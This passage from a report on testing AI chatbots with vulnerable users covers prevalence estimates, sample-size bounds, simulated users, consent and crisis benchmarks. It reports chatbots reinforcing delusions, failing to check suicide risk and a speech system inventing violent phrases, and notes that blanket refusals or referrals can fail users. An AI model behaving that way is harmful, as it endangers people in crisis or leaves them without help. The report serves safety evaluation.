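- If the true share is 0.14%, and a detector catches half of the real cases and wrongly flags nobody, it also flags 0.07%.

The true shares differ by a factor of seven. OpenAI did not publish its detection error rates with the estimates, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

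The three rows also overlap, because one person can show several signs. The total for October 2025 would be 1.2 million people with complete overlap and 2.96 million, or 0.37% of users, with none. The weekly figures are not enough to calculate a yearly one. The yearly total for signs of psychosis or mania would be 560,000 if the same people showed them every week, and about 29 million if different people did each week. The actual total is between these figures, and probably well above the lower one, because crises begin and end.

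Clinicians worked more on judging ChatGPT's answers than on counting its users. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped in one or more ways, such as writing ideal answers, analysing and rating responses, or advising on the approach. OpenAI also had outside experts review its definitions, and clinicians endorsed its choice of priorities. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses from old and new models.

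Combining the head counts with OpenAI's test scores would be a mistake, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly and warned that the error rates do not represent normal traffic. An automated evaluation found that the updated model behaved as desired in 92% of difficult mental health conversations. Multiplying the other 8% by 560,000 users therefore gives a meaningless figure of 44,800 people.

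OpenAI's main follow-up, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), introduced "safety summaries", which are short-lived notes about earlier signs of danger. Clinicians helped decide when the system should create them and how long it should consider them. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. The follow-up contains no new prevalence figures.

### Estimating the groups that nobody has counted

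OpenAI's categories do not include dementia or intellectual disability. For these conditions, a developer can start with how common each one is in the general population and guess how many of the product's users have it.

The World Health Organization estimates that 57 million people had dementia in 2021, or about 0.7% of the world's population. *Prevalence of intellectual disability* (Maulik et al., 2011) combined 52 studies and found that about 1% of people have an intellectual disability. If people with these conditions were as likely to use ChatGPT as everyone else, its 1.2 billion weekly users would include about 8.4 million with dementia and 12 million with an intellectual disability. Their rate of use is probably much lower, particularly among people with advanced dementia. At a tenth of the general rate, the figures would be 840,000 and 1.2 million.

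These are planning figures and could easily be several times too high or too low. But even the lower figure for dementia matches the projection for psychosis or mania, and OpenAI has built dedicated tests for that group.

There is little data on how disabled people use AI. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* cites a survey in which 49% of chatbot users who reported a mental health condition used chatbots for mental health support. It also reports that 23.4% of American adults had a mental illness in the past year. Multiplying these figures would not give the share of all adults who use chatbots this way, because the 49% applies only to people who already use chatbots.

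A developer could get a better number by asking its own users. The Washington Group Short Set, a questionnaire used in many national censuses, has six questions about difficulty with seeing, hearing, walking, remembering or concentrating, self-care and communicating. Because the questions are about difficulty rather than diagnosis, they might have identified Wongbandue. They would still miss anyone unable to complete a survey, so there is reason to ask carers and support workers as well.

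### Ranking by number, severity and reversibility

Ranking the groups by multiplying the number of people by a severity score can wrongly put a minor annoyance ahead of a serious injury. Suppose 10 million users find a reminder annoying (severity 1) and 50,000 risk serious injury (severity 100). The products are 10 million and 5 million, so the annoyance ranks first.

It is safer to start with harms that are both severe and irreversible, then use the number of users to rank groups at the same level of harm. This also puts less weight on the least reliable figures. A death is clearly severe even if the estimate of how many users have dementia is off by a factor of ten.

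Under this rule, suicidal planning ranks first among OpenAI's three categories. Psychosis and mania probably rank second. Brooks was badly shaken but regained contact with reality after three weeks, and others may not. Emotional reliance is as common as suicidal planning but ranks third because most people can probably recover from it. Its rank is the least certain, since reliance can grow for months while the user feels that everything is going well.

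The team should not rank a group last just because it lacks a reliable count of those users. If the possible harm includes death, as it does for someone with dementia who leaves home to meet an AI persona, the team should find out how many such users it has before deciding they can wait.

### The dispute over listing vulnerable groups

The procedure produces a list of groups, and many scholars distrust such lists. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. If a chatbot has separate rules for older adults, ill people and isolated people, it is unclear which should apply. Applying the strictest one heavily restricts the person with the most needs.

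They also object that lists treat vulnerability as permanent, although a divorce or a diagnosis can make a safe person vulnerable within months. A label can also stigmatize, and it may lead a company to restrict a listed user who is in no danger while an articulate user in serious trouble gets no protection.

Risk also varies within groups. *From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices* (2026) makes this point about children, whose exposure depends partly on privilege and on decisions by guardians and platforms. Likewise, among children aged 6 to 10, air bags had mainly endangered those not wearing seat belts. The paper also describes how vulnerability often becomes a box to tick in European research funding forms.

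Lists can also direct attention away from the product. In *Vulnerable by Design*, Nyhan, Griffith and colleagues found that European and British rules define vulnerable users mainly by characteristics such as age and disability. Those definitions do not explicitly mention people with eating disorders, whom a stream of recommended dieting videos might harm, though some legal systems may count an eating disorder as a disability. Nyhan and colleagues argue that a recommendation system can itself make people vulnerable, whatever their characteristics.

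If testers abandon lists of vulnerable groups because anyone can be vulnerable, they don't know whom to recruit. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes how treating vulnerability as universal can hide differences that call for targeted protection, while focusing on groups can produce harmful labels. NHTSA has child dummies because someone listed children as a group to test. Some dangers also don't show up in a conversation. Xu and colleagues concede that a chatbot may gradually shape what a child expects from relationships without the child saying anything alarming, so age is the only available warning.

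They propose still using groups to identify where risk is likely, but basing the response on the situation. They describe five situations, in which the danger is to the user's physical safety, emotional control, beliefs, independent decisions or relationships. Each has warning signs, such as distress when the chatbot is unavailable or a request to confirm a suspicion.

That division suits the search for missing users. An incomplete list does little harm when it is used to recruit testers, because the team can add to it. Using a list to decide who may use a feature is much riskier, because the company has to label people and will mislabel some of them. The team can also use the situations to check the list for gaps. Brooks belonged to no obvious group, but a team could have anticipated a user like him by asking who might want a chatbot to confirm an extraordinary belief.

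### Searching with disabled people's organisations

Disabled people can correct the list of assumptions before the developer turns it into a test plan. The developer could give an organisation run by disabled people the product and a list of its safeguards, and pay members to say which assumptions are false for them. The organisation could also help recruit testers, check that the test software works with assistive technology, and challenge the ranking. Its members need materials in accessible formats, enough time, and the power to add a hazard that the developer considers unlikely.

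Research with disabled participants has found problems that standard tests miss. Gadiraju and colleagues (2023), in *"I wouldn't say offensive but..."*, held 19 focus groups in which 56 disabled people questioned a chatbot about disability and annotated its replies. The participants rarely called the replies toxic, but they identified subtler stereotypes, such as disabled people as an inspiration to others or as people waiting for a non-disabled rescuer. A filter for offensive language would probably have passed most of these replies.

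*From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea et al., 2023) surveyed 61 people who stutter about speech recognition. A common complaint was that the system cut them off before they had finished, which suggests that its designers had assumed a pause meant the end of a sentence. The team then collected recordings from 91 people who stutter and adjusted the system. It cut speakers off 79% less often, and the share of words it got wrong fell from 25.4% to 9.9%. Much of the failure came from an assumption that engineers could change once they knew about it. Developers of automated vehicles had similarly not anticipated a wheelchair user who pushes herself backwards with her feet.

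Neither study was controlled by a disabled people's organisation, so they show the value of asking disabled people but not the value of any particular way of doing so. Both also relied on people who could join a discussion or complete a survey. People with advanced dementia or severe intellectual disabilities may need a supporter to take part, and the supporter's view can replace theirs.

Temporary states pose a different problem, because nobody can responsibly recruit a test panel of people in the middle of a manic episode. People who have recovered from one can describe what they would have typed, which warnings they would have ignored and what might have persuaded them to stop. They may also know what they hid from their doctors. The clinical work OpenAI described in October 2025 is a poor substitute for that knowledge.

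## Choosing whom to test, and how many

Once a team has ranked the groups its tests left out, it has to decide how many people from each to test. Random sampling works well for common groups but badly for rare ones. For example, OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A random sample of 10,000 users would include about 15 such people. A sample of 1,000 would include one or two on average, and about one in five samples of that size would include none.

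If nobody in the sample of 10,000 comes to harm, the team can be fairly confident that the harm rate among all users is below 0.03%. But only 15 people in the sample show signs of suicidal planning, and for users like them the same result is compatible with a harm rate of about 18%.

### The rule of three

Both bounds come from one calculation. If the true harm rate is p, a single test passes without harm with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

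(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 15 tests, p is 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or 18.1%. If the true rate were higher than that, more than 95% of such samples would include at least one person who was harmed. Somewhat lower rates remain quite possible, since a sample of 15 would still show no harm about one time in five if the true rate were 10%.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the **rule of three**. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). The rule slightly overstates the bound. For 15 tests it gives 20% instead of 18.1%, but for 30 or more the difference is at most half a percentage point.

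| Clean tests within the group | 95% upper bound on the group's harm rate | Random users needed to find that many people |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% | 10,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 40,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 200,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 million |

The exact minimum for a 1% bound is 299 tests without harm. If one test ends in harm, the minimum rises to 473, and if two do, it rises to 628. A team that fixes the fault has to restart the count, because the earlier passes came from a different version of the system, and every model update raises the same problem.

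A 1% bound is not very reassuring either. OpenAI's 0.15% figure represents 1.2 million people, and 1% of them is 12,000. Showing that a risk of death is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 tests within the group without a failure. The right threshold depends on how bad the harm is, and developers have little guidance on setting one. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 791 measures of whether AI systems meet ethical principles and found little documentation of what result should make a developer change anything. Only about a quarter of the measures covered how users interact with a system's output.

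### What the rule assumes

The rule applies to independent tests, but several conversations with the same person are not independent. Suppose 30 people have 10 conversations each, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.3. Survey statisticians would divide the total by a "design effect", here 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7. The 300 conversations count as about 81 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.7%.

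The people tested must also represent the group. Three hundred volunteers from a support network for survivors of a suicidal crisis have all survived and found support, so finding no harm among them is weak evidence that the system is safe for someone who has told nobody about their crisis.

Finally, raters have to recognise harm. If they miss half of the harmful replies, the upper bound on the rate of harm roughly doubles. Even experts can disagree about a case. In a Kenyan test described in *SIM-UT* (2026), a framework for testing medical triage chatbots, a chatbot sent a case of vaginal bleeding to clinician review when the reference answer was emergency care. The evaluators scored this as "one tier below" the right answer, but the service's clinical lead called it "a miss". In a run of 300 tests with no other harmful replies, counting this one as harmful would raise the upper bound from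 1% to 1.6%.

### Sampling a small group on purpose

The average from a random sample also changes little when harm to a small group increases. Suppose the system harms 20% of users who show signs of suicidal planning and 0.1% of everyone else. If about 15 of 10,000 users are in that group, the system harms about 3 of them and 10 other users, for an overall rate of 0.13%. If the group's rate doubled to 40%, the overall rate would rise only to 0.16%, and a team could easily mistake that increase for noise.

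**Stratified sampling** avoids this by dividing users into groups, or strata, and setting a number of tests for each. **Oversampling** means testing more people from a group than its share of users would warrant. With the rates above, a team that tested 300 people from the small group and 3,000 others would find about 60 cases of harm in the small group and 3 among the others. Pooling them gives 63 out of 3,300, or 1.9%, which is about fifteen times the rate across all users. **Reweighting** corrects this by multiplying each group's rate by its real share of users and adding the results: 0.0015 × 20% + 0.9985 × 0.1% = 0.13%.

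The reweighted figure is only as accurate as the estimate of the group's prevalence. If the group's real share were 0.3%, the overall rate would be 0.16%. The group's own rate would still be 20%, which is a good reason to report it separately.

Stratifying a sample helps only if the strata are based on what puts users at risk. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people judge medical scenarios. They recruited 1,298 British adults and stratified the sample to reflect the country's demographics. That is a sound design for estimating how the public as a whole would do, but a condition affecting 0.15% of people would appear in only about two of the 1,298.

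**Worst-group reporting** means publishing the lowest group's result next to the average. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an AI agent completed online shopping tasks, such as returning an order, for real people. The average success rate for American participants was 45.2%, with 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). For AAVE speakers aged 55 and over, it was 33.4%.

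The researchers aimed for about 40 people in each group but could recruit only 22 for that one. At four tasks each, they could collect at most 88 results, so the margin of error is about 10 points either way even if every task counts as independent. Scores from small groups often vary widely, and the worst score in a table may be the worst only by chance. A worst-group score therefore needs a confidence interval.

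Testing many groups also increases the number of tests needed per group. With 20 groups and a separate 95% bound for each, one bound could be wrong on average. Being 95% confident that all 20 bounds hold takes about 600 clean tests per group instead of 300, or 12,000 in all.

Finding the people is usually harder than testing them. In our example, a team that screened random users would need about 200,000 completed questionnaires to find 300 such people. Recruiting through clinics and charities is much faster, but it reaches only people who are already in touch with one.

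### Pulse oximeters: two volunteers out of ten

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, so skin pigment can affect the reading. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears such devices for sale, recommended in 2013 guidance that they be tested on at least 10 healthy volunteers. At least two volunteers or 15% of the group, whichever was larger, were to have dark skin. For most sensors, the FDA looked for a pooled error of no more than 3 percentage points, measured as the root-mean-square difference from blood samples.

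Pooling the volunteers' results makes that target easy to hit. If the error is 2 points for eight volunteers with light skin and 4.5 points for two with dark skin, the pooled error is √(0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 4.5²) = 2.7 points. The device passes, although it misses the target for the two with dark skin as a group.

In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, Sjoding and colleagues (2020) later used hospital records to compare oximeter readings with blood samples taken at nearly the same time. When the oximeter showed a fairly reassuring 92–96%, the blood sample showed a seriously low oxygen level, under 88%, in 88 of 749 measurements from Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 from white patients (3.6%). Race is only a rough stand-in for skin tone, much as age was for closeness to an air bag.

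Many manufacturers may not have followed even the 2013 recommendation, which was voluntary. Sleep Review, a trade magazine, reports an analysis of the summaries the FDA publishes when it clears a device. Only 25% of summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the guidance. Some manufacturers may have tested a diverse group without mentioning it in the summary.

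In January 2025 the FDA proposed a much larger test. According to MedTech Dive, it would include at least 150 people spread across three skin-tone groups. Testers would classify each person's skin tone by eye on the ten-shade Monk scale and also calculate it from an objective measurement. The FDA also wants new devices shown to perform comparably across skin tones to carry a prominent label.

Nearly two years later, FDA's draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, is still not binding and is marked "Not for Implementation". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the final version is a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, which the agency will publish if resources permit. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* summarises a critique by Lipnick, Ehie and colleagues, who welcome the draft but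 warn that it could have unintended negative consequences unless it is refined. They also note that researchers first reported the problem nearly 40 years ago.

Some manufacturers have not waited. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Philips markets a sensor that the FDA cleared in July 2026 as having an error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. If that figure pools all skin tones, a hospital still needs to know the error for patients with the darkest skin.

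### Recruiting the speakers whom software misunderstands

Speech recognition shows how much a developer can gain by recruiting a rare group directly. The standard measure is the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. After Lea and colleagues adjusted their system, its word error rate for people who stutter was still about 10%.

Dysarthric speech, which is slurred or slow because the speaker has limited muscle control, can be harder still to recognize. Green and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech*, asked 432 people with various speech impairments to record at least 300 short phrases each. Systems trained on typical speech had a median error rate of 31%. Adapting the systems to each speaker lowered the median to 4.6%, but only for people able to record hundreds of phrases, which can be hard for those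 who find speaking tiring.

More recent work aims to build one system for everybody. The Speech Accessibility Project has collected recordings from people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng et al.) describes a competition using more than 400 hours of speech from over 500 people. The best entry had an error rate of 8.11%, a large improvement on 31%, though the two test sets differ. If errors fell independently, that rate would still put at least one mistake in about half of all eight-word sentences.

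Error rates also count every mistake equally. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's Whisper system invented phrases in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia and in 1.2% of recordings of a comparison group. They judged about 38% of the inventions harmful, for example because they described violence that nobody had mentioned. A team that tracked only the average error rate could miss these inventions and the harm they can cause.

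### Actors and old conversations

When people are too hard to find or too unwell to recruit, developers use stand-ins. These can be clinicians, actors or language models, and there is some evidence that people play the part better than models do. *The Average Patient* (2026) drew on a study in which 39 uninjured students pretended to have an injury for financial gain. On a questionnaire about post-traumatic symptoms, they answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same total score. For each of 17 language models playing an injured student, the figure was 37% or lower. The models reported too many symptoms, each at a moderate level. But the sample was small, and filling in a questionnaire is much easier than sustaining a conversation.

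Actors are expensive, and they can only play what they know about. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) warns that designers may mistake a simulated disability for lived experience, and cites evidence that such exercises can lower people's opinion of what disabled people can do. Written profiles are also limited by what their writers know. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), professionals recruited online invented the vulnerable clients. All had postgraduate degrees and reported relevant experience, but, like Rottenberg's therapist, they may not know what real clients keep from them.

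Past conversations contain real users' words, including misspellings, half-finished thoughts and things that people do not tell a doctor. As tests, however, they underrepresent people whom the product drove away early, because those people left few messages. The users were also replying to the old model, so once a new model answers differently, the rest of the transcript no longer follows.

*SIM-UT* addresses the second problem by turning real conversations into profiles for a language model to act out. Staff at triage services in Kenya, South Africa and India checked the profiles. Even so, the real conversations were longer and more varied than the simulated ones, and the paper concludes that live monitoring is still necessary.

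### How faithful are simulated users?

Language models can simulate thousands of users overnight without putting anyone at risk. Research from 2026 supports using these simulations to find faults, but not to bound the harm rate.

Simulated users tend to be too easy to help. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, which made the agents look more successful than they were with people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing.

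Testing a medical chatbot without real users can hide a failure almost completely. Bean and colleagues tested older models, such as GPT-4o, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the whole scenario. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, partly because they often left out important symptoms. Simulated users scored better than people, and their scores correlated only weakly with the human results.

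Subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated score would not correct for this, because the error varies by task and by user. In tests by Seshadri and colleagues, simulated users made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse than it was on the hardest ones. The average gap between simulated and human results was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7). Changing the model that played the user could move the agent's score by almost 9 points.

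Simulated psychiatric patients resemble one another more than real patients do. *The Average Patient* compared 17 models with real people who had the same total scores on symptom questionnaires, and found that the simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less. On a depression questionnaire, at least 99% of their responses reported every symptom other than suicidal thoughts, compared with roughly half of real people's responses. Models told they were mildly depressed typically gave answers indicating moderate depression. Larger models and added reasoning did not remove the pattern.

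This uniformity can make a test worthless. In the same study, an AI interviewer tried to identify which symptoms each simulated patient had. When the patients were based on real symptom profiles, the interviewer was right about 96–98% of symptoms, while a dummy program that always answered "present" scored 81%. When the patients were given only a level of depression severity, they had almost every symptom, so the test could not distinguish the interviewer from the dummy.

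Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, found a similar problem in 28,800 simulated responses from four models. Individual cases usually made clinical sense, and 97.3% of those with elevated scores met a basic diagnostic rule for depression. As a group, however, the cases did not match any real population. Two models shrank the differences between ethnic groups found in American survey data, and the other two flattened or reversed them. A clinician checking transcripts one at a time would be unlikely to notice the mismatch.

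Simulated patients also recover too quickly. In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) tracked how conversations about depression developed. Simulated patients began to move past the stage where they were stuck on a problem by about their third message, while over 40% of the human messages were still at that stage throughout the first 16. A chatbot tested on such patients could appear to be helping when it was not. Because access to clinical data is limited, the human conversations came from crowd workers and actors, so even this comparison is weak evidence about people in an actual crisis.

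The evidence is thinner for cognitive impairment. *Beyond Prompt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) altered a model's internal activity to imitate a particular deficit, such as poor memory, and controlled its severity through the probability of applying the change to each word or word fragment. Human raters found the result more authentic than other simulators. But the paper derived the deficit from examples written by a language model, because suitable clinical recordings are scarce and sensitive, and it notes that its severity setting does not correspond directly to a clinical score. *DemMA* (2026), a dementia simulator, likewise presents avoiding sensitive real-world data as an advantage. This helps protect privacy, but a simulator built without such data needs a separate check against real people.

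Language models also portray disabled people too favourably. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) compared real Reddit posts by disabled people with posts that three models, all now old, wrote in their place. The models often idealised disabled people's lives and left out the difficulties. A test user who always copes well will rarely reveal what happens when someone is struggling.

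A failure with a simulated user is worth investigating, but 300 simulated conversations without a failure do not justify the 1% bound. The bound requires a sample of independent, representative users, and simulated patients are often too alike, too cheerful and too articulate to provide one. In *The Average Patient*, giving each simulated patient a different real person's symptom profile restored half to two thirds of the missing variety in interviews. A team that does this should also run some of the same tests with real members of the group and publish the difference in results.

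### Consent and people in crisis

Most tests should count unsafe replies rather than injuries, because raters can judge replies without anyone in danger having to read them. Using the sample sizes above to count injuries would be indefensible, since 300 live tests at a true harm rate of 20% would injure about 60 people. Live conversations should come later, with a clinician able to take over, and should stop at the first serious failure, which at a 20% rate would come on the fifth test on average.

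Excluding everyone who has ever been suicidal is too cautious. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi et al., 2014) reviewed 13 studies and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people whom researchers had asked about suicide. That supports interviewing people about past crises and having them judge recorded replies, but not exposing someone in a current crisis to an untested chatbot, which might do much worse than ask a question.

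Companies can often run such tests without outside review, because US federal rules on human research mainly cover studies that the government funds or the FDA regulates. In January 2023 Rob Morris, a co-founder of the online support service Koko, announced that about 4,000 people had received messages written with the help of GPT-3. Critics objected that users had not given informed consent. A company can avoid that dispute by paying for an independent ethics review even when the law does not require one.

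A signature is weak evidence of consent from someone with dementia or an intellectual disability. The researcher should ask the person to explain in their own words what will happen, what could go wrong and how to stop. Because the ability to decide can change within hours, the researcher should ask again at each session. A relative or legal representative may have to give formal permission, but the session should end if the participant becomes upset or turns away. Payment should not depend on finishing the session.

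Advance consent can help researchers study temporary states. Someone with bipolar disorder could agree while well to share their chatbot conversations from any future manic episode, and could withdraw them afterwards. This doesn't increase the person's exposure to the chatbot, because they would have been using it anyway. But the researchers have to decide beforehand what they will do if they see someone in danger. Ticking a box in a product's terms of use is a poor substitute for this kind of consent, particularly since details of a crisis can identify someone even after the company has removed their name.

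Raters also need some protection. The five students who rated transcripts for *The Average Patient* knew beforehand that some contained role-played thoughts of death or self-harm, and they could stop at any time.

These limits will leave some groups with very few tests. A team that could responsibly test only 15 people should report that it tested 15 and that the harm rate could be as high as 18%, instead of writing "no harm found".

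## Judging whether an answer is safe for this person

Even when a test includes the right people, someone has to decide whether each answer was safe for them. Suppose a user asks how to pay off a credit card faster, and a chatbot recommends putting every spare dollar towards the card. That is sound advice for someone with a steady salary, but it could be dangerous for someone who is behind on the rent and skipping doses of heart medication to save money. A rater who sees only the question and the answer has no reason to mark the answer down.

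**Context-aware evaluation** means scoring an answer for a described person instead of an unspecified user. Kempermann and colleagues measured how much difference this makes.

### The same answer, with and without a profile

The researchers collected Reddit posts asking for advice and used a language model to turn them into 48 general questions about health and money. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all current in 2025, answered them. The researchers then paired the answers with the clients professionals invented for the study. Each of the eight themes, such as debt management, had three clients at each level of vulnerability (low, medium and high). The highly vulnerable clients had several problems that made one another worse, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation.

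A **judge model**, a language model that scores other models' answers, rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). Its instructions covered how likely and how severe harm would be, and whether the answer included adequate safeguards. It scored the answers once without a client's profile and once with it.

| Client's vulnerability | Score without the profile | Score with the profile |
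|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5–6 |
| Medium, question about money | 5 | About 5 |
| Medium, question about health | 5 | About 4 |
| High | 5 | 3 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The drop for highly vulnerable clients appeared with all three chatbots and in both subjects.

The scores for low-vulnerability clients show that the judge model did not mark answers down just for coming with a profile. It may still have marked them down whenever the profile described someone poor, ill and alone, whatever the answer contained. Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the judge against human experts. A useful check would be to have the judge score advice a specialist had written for such a client. If the score stayed near 3, the judge would be reacting to the profile rather than the advice.

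Three profiles per level and theme are also too few to represent real users, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

### When users describe themselves

Real users often mention their circumstances, which might lead a chatbot to give safer advice. In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts from a client's profile to the question. They chose the facts using two rankings of 14 kinds of information. Professionals ranked the kinds by their relevance to safety, and 100 regular chatbot users per theme ranked them by how likely they were to mention each one.

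The rankings were surprisingly similar, with an average of 4.5 of the top five facts matching for health questions and 3.75 for money questions. But these users were predicting their own behaviour, and someone who is ashamed of a debt may leave it out when asking a real question.

Adding five facts raised the scores for highly vulnerable clients from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score without a profile. The experiment stopped at five facts, so it did not show whether the chatbots needed the other nine or failed to use the five they had. A chatbot that lacks information could ask for it, but one that fails to use the information it has needs a different fix. Wongbandue told Billie about his stroke and his confusion, but the replies became no safer.

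### Safety tests without a particular user

Few standard safety tests describe a user. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks, which are fixed procedures for testing and comparing models, and sorts them by how well researchers know and understand the risks involved.

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Predefined and well understood, such as known ways of tricking a model | 170 |
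| Anticipated but not yet well understood | 33 |
| Documented in other research but rarely included in safety tests | 5 |
| Entirely unforeseen | 2 |

Unequal harm to vulnerable groups falls in the category with five benchmarks. That category also covers technical problems, such as input that differs from the training data, so fewer than five benchmarks may concern vulnerable people.

Most of the benchmarks also ignore how bad a failure is. Yu and colleagues found that 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, under which a tactless reply can count as much as one that puts a life at risk. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

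They propose first weighting each failure rate by how often the situation arises in real use:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

The paper's example combines refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, with data from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of the paper's four results do not match the formula, apparently because the shares for violence and sexual content were swapped. The last column below shows the formula's results for the paper's inputs.

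| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Expected unrefused queries per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | About 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | About 9,000 |

The refusal rates are fairly close, but the expected frequencies differ by a factor of about 800. Self-harm ranks last by frequency alone. To rank it level with sexual content, an evaluator would have to treat each unrefused self-harm query as about 800 times as serious. That may be reasonable when someone could die, but it is a value judgment that the evaluator should state.

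The formula also counts every refusal as a success, which makes sense when someone asks for dangerous information. But Sophie Rottenberg confided only in ChatGPT, and a flat refusal could have left her with nowhere to talk about suicide.

### Weighting by severity: the example of teenagers

Yu and colleagues accounted for severity in a trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers. They took the prevalence of each problem from survey data and weighted four levels of clinical urgency at 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. A judge model rated the replies on five counselling skills. The researchers then scaled up the results using an estimate that 5.4 million American teenagers have asked generative AI for mental health advice.

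An estimated 4.2% of teenagers' ChatGPT conversations about non-suicidal self-injury, or about 100,000 a month, receive a reply with too little empathy or understanding. The monthly figure depends on an assumed number of conversations per teenager, and it counts poor replies rather than injuries.

For suicide attempts, the paper estimates that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5. The gap arises because the estimate assumes that ChatGPT reaches 59% of these teenagers and Claude 3%, a ratio of about 20 to 1, so it does not show that Claude was safer. Both models gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time, and when each model's total is divided by its share of users, the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly 30% lower than Claude's. The 14-fold figure can help a regulator decide where an improvement would help the most people, but it is not useful to a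 parent choosing a chatbot.

### What counts as failure in a crisis

Between September 2025 and October 2026, researchers published several tests of how chatbots respond to psychosis or suicidal thoughts. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) used simulated conversations about delusions. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) used single messages from people with psychosis. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) checked VERA-MH, a suicide-risk test, against clinicians' ratings. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real conversations. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested companion apps alongside general chatbots.

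| Test | Source of the cases | Length | Examples of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Psychogenic Machine* | Scenarios based on reported cases | 12 steps | Reinforcing a delusion, enabling harm |
| Reese and colleagues | 16 messages adapted from clinical case descriptions | One message | Validating or challenging a delusion, not suggesting professional help |
| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | Simulated users at varying risk | 20 turns | Not checking whether the user is suicidal or in immediate danger |
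| Moore and colleagues | Transcripts from 18 people harmed during chatbot use | Up to 20 messages, with longer histories in a separate test | Endorsing a delusion, claiming romantic feelings, facilitating self-harm |
| Liao and colleagues | Six simulated users, based on suicide research | 20 turns | Any of nine behaviours, such as glorifying suicide or discouraging professional help |

Almost all the results were poor. Every model tested in *The Psychogenic Machine* tended to reinforce delusions. In the suicide-risk study, a judge model rated half of 90 conversations as potentially very harmful because the chatbot had not found out whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe.

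The scores are hard to compare, however, because the tests define a good answer differently. Reese and colleagues treat challenging or questioning a delusion as unsafe, since it may lead the person to look for more evidence. *The Psychogenic Machine* recommends teaching models to counter delusions without being confrontational. A gentle "Could there be another explanation?" might fail the first test but count in a chatbot's favour under the second approach, so a developer who chooses a test is also choosing a clinical policy on how to respond to delusions.

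Reese and colleagues also had no comparison messages from people without psychosis. A chatbot that referred every user to a psychiatrist would do well on several of their criteria, but its advice would be useless or insulting to most users.

### How harm builds up

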